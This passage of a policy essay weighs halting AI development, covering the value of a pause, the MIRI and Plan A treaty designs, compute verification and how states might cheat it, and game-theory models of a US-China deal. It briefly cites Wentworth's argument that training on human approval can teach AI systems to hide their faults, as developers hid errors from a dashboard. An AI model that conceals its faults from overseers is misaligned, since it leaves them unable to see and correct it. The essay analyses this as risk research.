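*FAQ* estimates the value of extra time. It supposes that a remedy, in this case a generation of much more intelligent people, will eventually make the world safe, and that until then there is a 5 percent chance each year that uncontrollable AI arrives. If the remedy comes after 40 years instead of 50, the chance of surviving until then rises by about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, the gain is about 1 point. The essay adds that making a pause one year longer is worth as much as getting the remedy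 one year sooner.

That equivalence gives a rough value for a year's pause. With a 5 percent yearly risk and a remedy 40 years off, one year free of risk raises the chance of survival from about 12.9 to 13.5 percent. At a yearly risk of 30 percent, which is closer to what people who expect superintelligence by about 2030 assume, the same pause adds practically nothing, because survival would be very unlikely with or without it. A pause is more valuable when a remedy is nearly ready. If the remedy were only five years off, a year's pause at that 30 percent risk would raise the chance of survival from about 17 to 24 percent.

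*FAQ* calls a pause a top priority but also asks what people would do with it. Pausing without making progress towards a lasting solution would be like bailing water out of a boat without patching the hull. A halt can therefore avert catastrophe only if people use the time to work towards such a solution, and the 80 percent in the worked example already assumes that they use it fairly well. Some supporters value delay even without a solution in view. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario argues that any delay gives humanity more time to find some miracle, but admits to being unable to guess what it would be.

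### Yudkowsky's warning

Step 4, that attention should go where actions change outcomes, sounds like common sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, warned against one way of abusing it in his April 2022 post "Death with Dignity", whose title was partly an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky thought humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment, and proposed that people judge their work by how much it improved the log odds of survival, however little it changed the probability.

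Yudkowsky imagines someone with a clever scheme that will almost certainly fail. The person reasons that everyone is dead anyway if it fails, so it makes sense to act as if it will work. One of Yudkowsky's objections is that people do this repeatedly. When they meet another unpleasant possibility, they decide that they are doomed if it is true and assume that it isn't. Someone who makes four independent assumptions like this, each with a 30 percent chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of less than 1 percent. Yudkowsky thinks nobody could reasonably make more than one such assumption.

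His more fundamental objection is that good luck is unlikely to take the form a planner has chosen in advance. If humanity does survive, he expects it to be because some people kept working on the problem as it really was and could therefore use a piece of luck that nobody had predicted. Desperate schemes divert money and talent from such people, and many do active harm. He uses "dignity" to mean "going on mentally living in the world you think is reality".

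Ignoring scenarios that only a halt could avert in effect assumes that the world doesn't need a halt. For someone who gives that a 50 percent chance of being true, it is a fairly modest assumption, but technical plans require many others. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's April 2025 safety plan depends, and says the plan fails if any of them fails. If each condition independently had a 90 percent chance of holding, there would be only a 43 percent chance that all eight held. The essay recommends plans that can succeed in several alternative ways. By that reasoning, a technical plan would be stronger with a halt as a fallback in case its conditions didn't hold.

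Supporters of a halt can be criticized in the same way. If they plan as if governments will agree to a halt because only a halt can save humanity, they are assuming a comfortable and improbable world. In 2022, Yudkowsky had no hope of such an agreement. He expected that if two leading developers backed off, a third would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

### Playing to your outs

Ladish (2022) replied within days in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, which accepts most of Yudkowsky's strategy but finds his slogan demoralising. The alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly does better to work out which cards could still win the game, called outs, and play as if one of them will come, even if it probably won't. Trying to limit the damage is tempting but usually means losing a little later.

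Ladish himself notes that this sounds like exactly what Yudkowsky had warned against. He answers by distinguishing comfortable improbabilities from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others will probably not come together in time. For example, an engineer can design an inspection system for data centres while thinking that governments will probably never use it.

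Some readers of the post were not convinced. A Magic player knows which cards are left in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive. One commenter warned that people who play to the outs they can think of may wreck others they never noticed. The commenter gave the example of buying time, since it is easy to imagine bad plans for doing that with terrible side effects. Another expected that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would work at cross-purposes. Ladish, who was working on things that an out might need, conceded in the discussion that he did not know of any outs himself.

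The formula keeps most of what is right on both sides, which is a strong reason to weight scenarios rather than ignore some of them. A plan that depends on four unlikely assumptions is valuable only in scenarios where all four hold, and the low credence in those scenarios reduces its score. Nobody has to pretend the assumptions are true to see that the plan is worth something. However, the formula doesn't protect against a badly chosen list of scenarios, and Yudkowsky's point about luck that nobody predicted is partly a complaint about such lists.

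*continue working on hard alignment don't give up* makes essentially this calculation. It multiplies the probability that alignment is hard by the value obtainable if it is, then compares the result with the same product for the case where alignment is easy. It favours the hard case because its author considers that case likely enough and has a plan that seems workable there. A defender of setting aside scenarios that only a halt could avert can accept this method and reply that no comparably workable plan exists for those scenarios.

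### Easy scenarios need no help either

If only scenarios where actions change outcomes deserve attention, those that will turn out well without help don't deserve it either. Wentworth (2022) uses this reasoning in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Where that method works for AI, people can see and correct the problems, so humanity probably survives. AI therefore kills people mostly in worlds where the method fails, and Wentworth argues that anyone who wants to reduce the risk should concentrate on those.

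Much of the essay is about how the method can fail. In one example, a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon learn to make their programs fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks training AI on human approval similarly fixes some faults and makes the remaining ones harder to see.

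Wentworth's argument is a reason to focus on difficult scenarios, while the set-aside argument is a reason to give less attention to the most difficult ones. The two are compatible, because an action helps in a scenario only if it is needed there and can work there. Wentworth's argument is about need, and it does not establish that anything would work in the worlds where trial and error fails. The set-aside argument considers only whether anything would work, so it gives no reason to think that the remaining scenarios need much help. *Different senses of alignment by default* applies both tests and so arrives at tractable worlds of intermediate difficulty.

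How many scenarios fall in the middle depends on where people set its limits. Someone who thinks AI companies will fix most faults in the ordinary course of business, and that no one can fix the rest, would put almost none there. If training hides faults, as in the failures Wentworth describes, governments will see fewer warnings and have less reason to halt development. Technical work that hides faults could therefore lower the chance of survival in scenarios that depend on a halt, whereas the worked example assumed that technical work made no difference in them.

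Pessimism about technical work can also be a reason to turn to governments. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* lists several approaches with a small chance of preventing disaster, including solving the technical problem and cooperating internationally to build many narrow AI systems instead of a general one. If the technical approach looks hopeless, effort should go to the others. This reasoning has the same form as the argument for setting aside scenarios that only a halt could avert, but it leads to nearly the opposite advice. Anyone who calls one approach hopeless has to compare it with the alternatives, which may be nearly as hopeless.

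### Preparing for a halt as an out

By 2026, people were using the language of outs to argue for a halt. The commenter who hoped for a miracle grants that there is too little political will to restrict AI research severely, but still wants most effort to go into preparing for "unlikely timelines in which we get lucky". The commenter thinks a sudden surge of political will to slow AI down is one of the most likely kinds of luck. If that happened, somebody would need a good enough plan ready. The commenter doubts that Plan A is one, because it lets researchers go on publishing their ideas, and a sufficiently efficient new method might not need giant data centres. Kokotajlo replied that restricting publication would hurt public understanding of the risks, but that he was open to a stricter version if the political will appeared and people could limit the damage.

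This is a better answer to step 2 than insisting that campaigners can change governments' minds. Suppose we cannot affect whether the political will for a halt appears, but there is a 10 percent chance that it will anyway, perhaps after an accident. Governments may still fail to achieve a lasting halt because they lack tested inspection methods or a draft treaty. If a unit of preparation raises their chance of success from 20 to 25 percent, it raises the overall chance of a halt by half a percentage point. In the worked example, x is then 0.5, and the preparation is worth 0.2 points of survival, against 0.5 for technical work. Technical work is therefore worth two and a half times as much, but that difference is well within the error of numbers like these.

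Defenders of the set-aside argument could reply that one person's year of work will not add close to 5 percentage points to the chance that a willing group of governments succeeds. That may be true once hundreds of people are working on the problem, but it is less obvious for the first few, particularly if governments would otherwise have no reliable way to check on one another.

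## Whether a halt could be designed and checked

Preparing for a halt is useful only if willing governments could enforce one, and they would need a way to detect the activity they had agreed to stop. AI training is harder to monitor than missiles, because it happens inside a building and produces a computer file. However, developers have so far needed thousands of specialised chips to build the most capable systems, and those chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board (2025) therefore identifies compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, as one of the most promising things to check.

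The two most detailed designs start by finding the world's AI chips and monitoring their use. MIRI's design is a halt that could last for decades. The other, Plan A, is a slowdown, but it needs many of the same mechanisms and would face many of the same attempts to cheat.

### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI development before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues argue that once such a system exists, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which would require more invasive measures.

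The main limit is on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, used to train a model. Countries would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is below what was used to train some models that are already public. Scher and his co-authors set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation makes a system dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do enormous damage.

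*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows how such limits might look in law. It sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations for post-training, the training that follows a model's first stage. Any additional training of a model older than the treaty also counts as post-training, which would prevent companies from getting around the ban by greatly improving models they already have. Before a mid-size run, a country would send its training code to a new international agency. The run could go ahead unless the agency objected or asked for more time within 30 days. In an emergency, the agency's head could change the thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council approved it. The council could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving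 cars.

Both texts require countries to move any group of AI chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to find, list and move all larger groups. The following table shows why a limit on chips is needed alongside a limit on training. It assumes each H100 runs at half its peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second.

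| H100 chips | Time for 10²² operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

Sixteen chips, the most that anyone could lawfully keep together outside a monitored site, would take about four years to perform the banned amount of computation. A thousand hidden chips would take a little over three weeks and would draw only about a megawatt of power. Inspectors would therefore have to find fairly small sites as well as the giant ones that satellites can see.

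To find the chips, intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Tracking only new chips would therefore leave a risk, even though it would be easier and new chips will soon far outnumber old ones. They also reject voluntary declarations, since each side would assume that the other was hiding some chips. Inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips at first, but tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips could later replace some visits.

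The agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Enforcement would rely on interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and espionage. Monitoring is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Approved training runs could use only methods from an agreed list, so an inspector who found an unfamiliar method would have evidence of forbidden research.

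Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If a country or company pursued superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. The proposal is vague about those means, but they would presumably include sabotage or force. It acknowledges drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, and new surveillance powers that a government could abuse.

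Scher and his co-authors don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter ones as leaders become more worried. They write that "there is not yet political will to implement this agreement", and they repeat the point in the abstract of the conference version, published in July 2026. There they also repeat their belief that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, and their warning that advances in AI could make it less effective.

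### How Plan A would work

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. *Introducing Plan A* calls the first step, joint control over new chips, easy. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, the United States and China, can make them. The two governments would tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send inspectors to check.

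The second step is to find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and the sellers' customer records would lead to many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of all existing chips. The countries would then move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where each country's auditors could inspect the other's equipment.

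Once the chips were being monitored, the parties would set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be. From the early 2030s, both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, until the pause planned for the mid-2030s. Existing companies would still train and sell AI, and their systems would be available worldwide. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth.

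Plan A assumes that China or the United States hides the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that this hidden project would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement and a decisive military advantage, because AI research requires many experiments and, with so few chips, the project could run only a small fraction as many as its legal competitors. This estimate is one reason Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two.

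Both figures are educated guesses about a search that nobody has tried. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, lists hidden projects as a research priority and says that members of the team had different intuitions about them and remain substantially uncertain. If the search missed 5 percent of the chips, a hidden project would have more than three times as much compute as the plan assumes, and the parties would probably have less time.

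A less technical gap is how the two countries would agree on what the ceiling means. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains at length how governments would see what chips are doing, but contains no procedure for deciding what chips are allowed to do. MIRI's numerical thresholds at least give the parties a default if they cannot agree. Someone would still need to change the thresholds, and the MIRI texts differ on who. The 2025 proposal starts with a council of the United States and China, while the draft treaty has a council of fifteen countries with one vote each.

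### Telling training from ordinary use

Even if inspectors find every chip, they still have to know what each one is doing. The same chips can run an existing model for customers and train a new one on the same day. Training a medical system can also look much like training a dangerous general one. MIRI's agreement deals with this resemblance mainly by restricting all large training runs, whatever their purpose, and allowing exceptions. Some harmless work would therefore have to stop or wait for permission.

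The first problem is easier to solve. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes two checks that inspectors could make. They could check that chips are used only for inference, which means running models that the parties have already permitted. Or they could let training continue and check that it stays within agreed limits, which is probably harder. A full halt on training needs only the first check. Plan A proposes using the first check initially and the second later.

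Training a model usually requires far more communication between machines than serving it to customers, so inspectors could restrict training by limiting that communication. When a model serves customers, mostly text goes in and out. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, an update with one byte per weight would take about 28 hours to send if every rack of chips were limited to 10 megabytes a second. Ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds or minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) studied such limits in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, supervised by MIRI's Scher. The main difficulty is that researchers have developed training methods in which machines communicate rarely and compress what they send, though there is little evidence about how well these methods work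 for the largest models.

A second approach is to record what goes in and out of the chips and check a sample. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that copy the traffic on a data centre's network. The operator commits to a record of the traffic, so it cannot change the record later. Inspectors then choose some entries at random and repeat the calculations behind them on separate machines in a sealed room. If the permitted model produced the recorded answers, the results should match. Neither country would have to trust chips made by the other.

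Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of the entries. If a fraction f of the entries is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance that they miss every false entry is (1 − f)ⁿ. If one entry in a thousand is false, that chance is less than 1 percent after 5,000 checks. But the second machine has to reproduce the first one's output exactly, and AI software often gives slightly different results from one run to the next. Operators would have to remove those differences and keep them out through every software update. The sealed room also has to stop a company's secrets from leaking to a foreign government. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, could avoid that problem, but they are still so slow that they are only a backup in the proposal.

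A cheat could also split training between two sites. Much of modern training is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Producing the answers is inference, so a monitored data centre could do it openly, as if for customers, while a much smaller hidden site used the answers to update the model. Limits on traffic in and out of the data centre would slow this down, but some legitimate uses, such as generating video, also need a lot of traffic. Lui warns against staking most technical and political effort on inference-only checks, though she does not want work on them to stop.

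Governments would learn little from any of this about AI outside data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to verify some agreements but sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons. A country will not readily let a rival examine the software in its drones. That is a serious problem for a treaty on military AI, but it matters less for a halt, because developers train the most advanced models in data centres.

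### Better methods leave no physical trace

AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. This is known as algorithmic progress, and it is harder to monitor than chips are. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same margin of safety, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

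Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might have no warning of another such discovery. An approach to AI unlike today's might need so little compute that watching data centres would be pointless.

This is why the MIRI agreement bans research, a step its authors say they dislike. The ban would probably work better on large public laboratories than on a few people working in secret. Anyone could still run experiments of up to 10²² operations without permission, which would take 16 chips about two weeks. Secret researchers could use these to test new ideas, but they could not easily find out whether the ideas worked at a much larger scale. The ban would also remove most of what speeds up a research field, such as conferences, published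 papers, investors and well-paid jobs, so it could slow progress a great deal without stopping it.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and requires companies to publish their research. The AI Futures Project argues that openness would show each country what the other was doing and make the rules easier to enforce. It would also reduce the incentive to race, since nobody could benefit for long from a secret method. The drawback is that a hidden project would get the latest methods without having to develop them. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* suggests that governments could limit this by favouring methods that work only with very large amounts of compute. The choice between secrecy and openness depends largely on whether hidden projects or unobserved legal ones are more dangerous, and there is little evidence on that question.

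### What smaller training runs mean for compute limits

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company trains its models with less compute than outsiders had thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He says algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what models can do.

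The next day, backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure is "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Plan A allows companies to publish their methods on the assumption that only monitored data centres have enough chips to use them. backslashN fears that unmonitored chips may soon be enough, or already are. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may well have used more.

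Kaplan's figure is a serious problem for any agreement that sets its limit around 10²⁶ operations, because most of the year's Claude models would have been legal under that limit. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, so it would still have stopped a model trained with close to 10²⁶. But if the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, developers could build an equally capable model with 10²⁴ operations in a little over four years, or in two years if it falls to a tenth. The margin is already smaller for the models that used considerably less than 10²⁶. A limit on compute would therefore work for a few years at most, unless the parties keep lowering it or manage to slow down research.

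The figure also raises the estimate of what a hidden project could do. With published methods, 100,000 hidden H100s could carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. A government that had hidden that many chips could then match a leading model from 2026 fairly easily. Plan A's estimate of more than a decade could still be right, because it covers the time from such a model to runaway self-improvement. The compute used in a final training run doesn't include the many experiments developers needed to discover how to do it, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A hidden project would have to do any further research with few chips, but it would start closer to its goal than the older, higher estimates imply.

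One way round the problem is to limit what models can do instead of how much compute they use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A better algorithm lowers the loss even if the amount of compute stays the same, so a limit on loss does not go out of date in the way a compute limit does. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. Pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. It also works as a limit only if a developer hands over the model or its results, so it cannot help inspectors find secret models.

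### Davidson's "dry tinder" objection

A deal could also make the danger worse if it later broke down, as Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A would pause software progress around 2030, just before AI could begin to improve itself rapidly, but let companies keep building chips, so more computing power would be available if the pause collapsed. Forbidden methods would accumulate too, because companies would publish their discoveries and the parties would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could start using all the forbidden methods at once.

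Davidson calculates how much faster runaway self-improvement would become as compute grows. In the scenario, the world's total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast, so it would be about 25 times (5²) as fast in 2033 and roughly 600 times (5⁴) as fast in 2040. A process that would have taken a year without a deal might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that feared its rival could complete this process within days would be tempted to do it first.

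How much this should count against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. If racing to superintelligence were 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster race could hardly be worse. Davidson is more worried about a world in which a shortage of chips would have prevented runaway self-improvement and the risk of extinction was only about 10 percent. In that world, the deal could create the danger it was meant to prevent. But people would have had several more years to study alignment by the time the deal collapsed, so a fast race in 2033 might still be safer than a slow one in 2029.

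The AI Futures Project proposes enforcing a halt through a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless the other kept sending them encrypted permission to run. If either country broke the deal, the other could cut off permission and bomb the data centres, destroying the accumulated chips before anyone could make much use of them.

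Davidson doubts that this would work. Inspectors might need days to confirm a violation, and by then the cheating country could have finished, or at least have copied its new model to another site. It might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend its data centres. He worries most that a government might not carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation discourages countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would discourage the victim from punishing the cheat. China, for example, would expect to lose its own data centres if it destroyed America's. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which might be most of the economy by the 2030s. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval, but this would mean trusting AI with a decision that might start a war.

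Davidson's preferred alternative is to freeze the number of chips and allow slow, controlled progress in software. Fewer chips would then be available if the deal failed. The parties could also add chips later, whereas nobody would want to destroy a huge stock they had already built. But new software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does, and getting more capable AI from the same chips may require systems whose reasoning people cannot read. Davidson is not sure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

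The MIRI agreement has less of this problem because it bans the research that would produce dangerous methods. But it leaves existing chips in place and allows factories to make more under supervision. MIRI acknowledges that a country could therefore break the agreement and resume development quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if everyone dismantled their chips and factories. MIRI kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI and governments would find the agreement easier to accept. That compromise is reasonable early on, when the stock of chips is small, but it becomes riskier every year that factories add to it.

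### How an agreement would end

A government deciding whether to join will want to know how it could get out. In a July workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight sets of international agreements, including the main nuclear treaties and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover members who want to leave before then.

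Finke assumes an agreement that caps the compute used in training, and imagines the parties raising the cap in stages as AI becomes safer to develop. A good condition for raising it should track the danger, be easy to verify, leave governments enough control over their own affairs, and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it isn't tied to whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last year before it preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger better, though governments might disagree with its verdict or hesitate to give it so much power. If the council only had to certify that researchers had solved a list of technical problems, companies would have a strong incentive to meet the list's wording and ignore its purpose.

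Finke recommends combining several of these. The agreement would run for a fixed period, and at its start the parties would create an organisation to work out the conditions that would apply afterwards. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a major AI data centre to date, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. The notice period would give little protection against a member that already had the chips. If self-improvement could finish in two weeks, as Davidson fears for 2033, a country that wanted to win would not give notice.

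Leaving the cap unchanged would not keep AI at the same level either. If the compute needed for a given result kept falling to a third each year, then after ten years the same amount of compute would achieve what takes about 59,000 times as much today. Research limits are meant to prevent this, but if they only partly worked, the parties would have to lower the cap to keep AI at the same level. They would probably find it much harder to agree on lowering the cap than on raising it.

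The MIRI proposal would lift its restrictions only after alignment researchers had years of success and agreed on which methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI further. Plan A would hand some powers of government to AI around 2040, once people are very sure that it is aligned. Both plans require someone to decide that AI is safe enough, but no known test can show that a superintelligence is safe. The countries that lose most from the restrictions would have reason to declare success early.

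### What exists now and what would take one to two years

Governments could already do the cruder parts of either plan. They can control chip exports, demand sales records, watch large sites by satellite, measure their electricity use, send inspectors and order data centres to shut down. But they cannot yet be confident that a rival's data centre, if left running, is not training a new model. The blogger David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, therefore concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off. In principle, a halt could leave people the AI they already use, but one that had to satisfy suspicious governments this year would probably take it away, at least for a time.

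In July 2026, the network recorders, traffic limits and sample checks that would let data centres switch back on were one to two years from being ready, according to *Introducing Plan A*. This estimate assumes that somebody pays for the work, so the date depends partly on what governments and donors do. The field is small. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers working on the technology, and just over 100 people attended a workshop on verifying AI in May, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*. Prototypes would also have to survive attacks by a government's best hackers, which is much harder than working in a demonstration. Harack argues that spending on research now would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security.

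A slowdown could start with simpler audits. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job their chips do and disclose how much compute goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent and uses much of the rest to serve customers. They concede that the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with additional checks. Such audits could begin within one country, before any treaty, but they would miss chips that a company or government left out of its records.

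## Whether rival states would agree to stop

Inspections are useful only if governments want to stop and will let foreign auditors in. Two rivals might fail to agree on a halt because each wants to race regardless of what the other does, or because each is willing to stop but afraid of stopping alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for each problem.

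### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Imagine that the United States and China each choose once between halting and racing, without knowing the other's choice. The invented numbers in the table show how much each country would value each outcome.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 10 each | 10 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One country halts alone | 0 for that country | 0 for that country |
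| One country races alone | 12 for that country | 6 for that country |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects would do well if both kept silent, but each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. The payoffs here have the same structure. If China halts, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by halting. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and nothing by halting. Racing is better in both cases, and China's position is the same, so both race and each gets 2 instead of the 10 it would have had if both had halted. Promises to halt don't help, since each side would gain by breaking them.

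In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. In this game, halting together is worth 10 to each country and racing alone is worth only 6, so a country that expects its rival to halt prefers to halt too. If it expects its rival to race, it still prefers to race, because racing is then worth 2 and halting is worth 0. If a country thinks its rival will halt with probability p, halting is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p), so halting is at least as good when p is 1/3 or more. Neither country needs the threat of a penalty to keep its word, but mistrust could still lead both to race.

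### How detection changes the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose inspectors catch a country that races alone with probability q, and the other country then races too. The cheat gets 2 if they catch it and 12 if they don't, which is 12 − 10q on average. Halting is still worth 10p, while racing is now worth p(12 − 10q) + 2(1 − p). Halting is at least as good when

q × p ≥ 0.2.

Inspections can be good enough even if they are far from perfect. A government that is 80 percent sure its rival will halt needs inspectors to catch only 25 percent of cheating. If it is only 50 percent sure, they must catch 40 percent. If they catch 60 percent, cheating is worth 6 on average, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

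This condition is a little too strict because it assumes a country gains nothing from catching its rival cheating. A country that finds its rival racing could race too, and get 2 instead of 0. Counting this benefit lowers the required detection rate from 40 to 33 percent for a government that is 50 percent sure its rival will comply, and from 100 to 56 percent for one that is only 20 percent sure.

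The condition is too lenient because it assumes that inspectors catch a cheating state before it gains a lasting advantage, which Davidson doubts in the case of Plan A. So q has to mean the chance of catching a cheating state soon enough to prevent that advantage.

### How beliefs about the danger decide which game it is

People who think a treaty is hopeless usually describe something like a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024, arguing that any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that a country a few months behind might stay behind forever. The writer Hunter Ash thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a country can own a nuclear weapon without using it, while people who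 fear AI believe that building a superintelligence already amounts to using it. Ash adds that a country whose rival secretly built one that worked would have nothing to retaliate with, and concludes that deterrence works only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

The essay replies with a simple model. Let W be the value of winning the race with an AI that the winner controls, and let losing to such an AI be equally bad, at −W. Let r be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, and D the harm to everyone if that happens. A joint halt is worth 0. A country that races alone gets (1 − r)W − rD on average, so it prefers a joint halt when

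r > W / (W + D).

The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of catastrophe is below that threshold and a stag hunt when it is above. If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. Ash's figure is therefore right only for someone who thinks extinction is no worse than victory is good. The essay argues that cooperation with China should be possible by the companies' own estimates, since Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10 percent or more.

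That conclusion is correct within the model but weaker than it sounds. Above the threshold, an agreement can hold once each side trusts the other. The model also determines how much trust this requires, since halting is worthwhile only if p is at least (1 − r)W / (rD). The next table assumes that catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good.

| Chance that the winner loses control | How sure a country must be that its rival will halt |
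|---|---|
| 5% | No amount of trust is enough |
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

At 10 percent, a government would have to be certain that its rival would halt before halting itself, and governments are never certain of this. At 20 percent, it could halt even if it thought its rival was slightly more likely to race. Evidence that raised leaders' estimates by ten percentage points could therefore help a treaty as much as a large improvement in inspections.

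In reply to Ash, the essay notes that the harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, but that harm does affect how much a country must trust its rival. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, a government that puts r at 20 percent must be about 71 percent sure that its rival will stop, instead of 44 percent. So even if Aschenbrenner and Ash are wrong about which game the states are playing, they may still be right that fear of losing makes it hard to stop.

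Both governments also have to see the danger. Suppose China puts r at 20 percent and the United States puts it at 3 percent. China would halt if it trusted the United States to do the same, but the United States would race whatever China did. If China knew this, it would race too.

### When neither game fits

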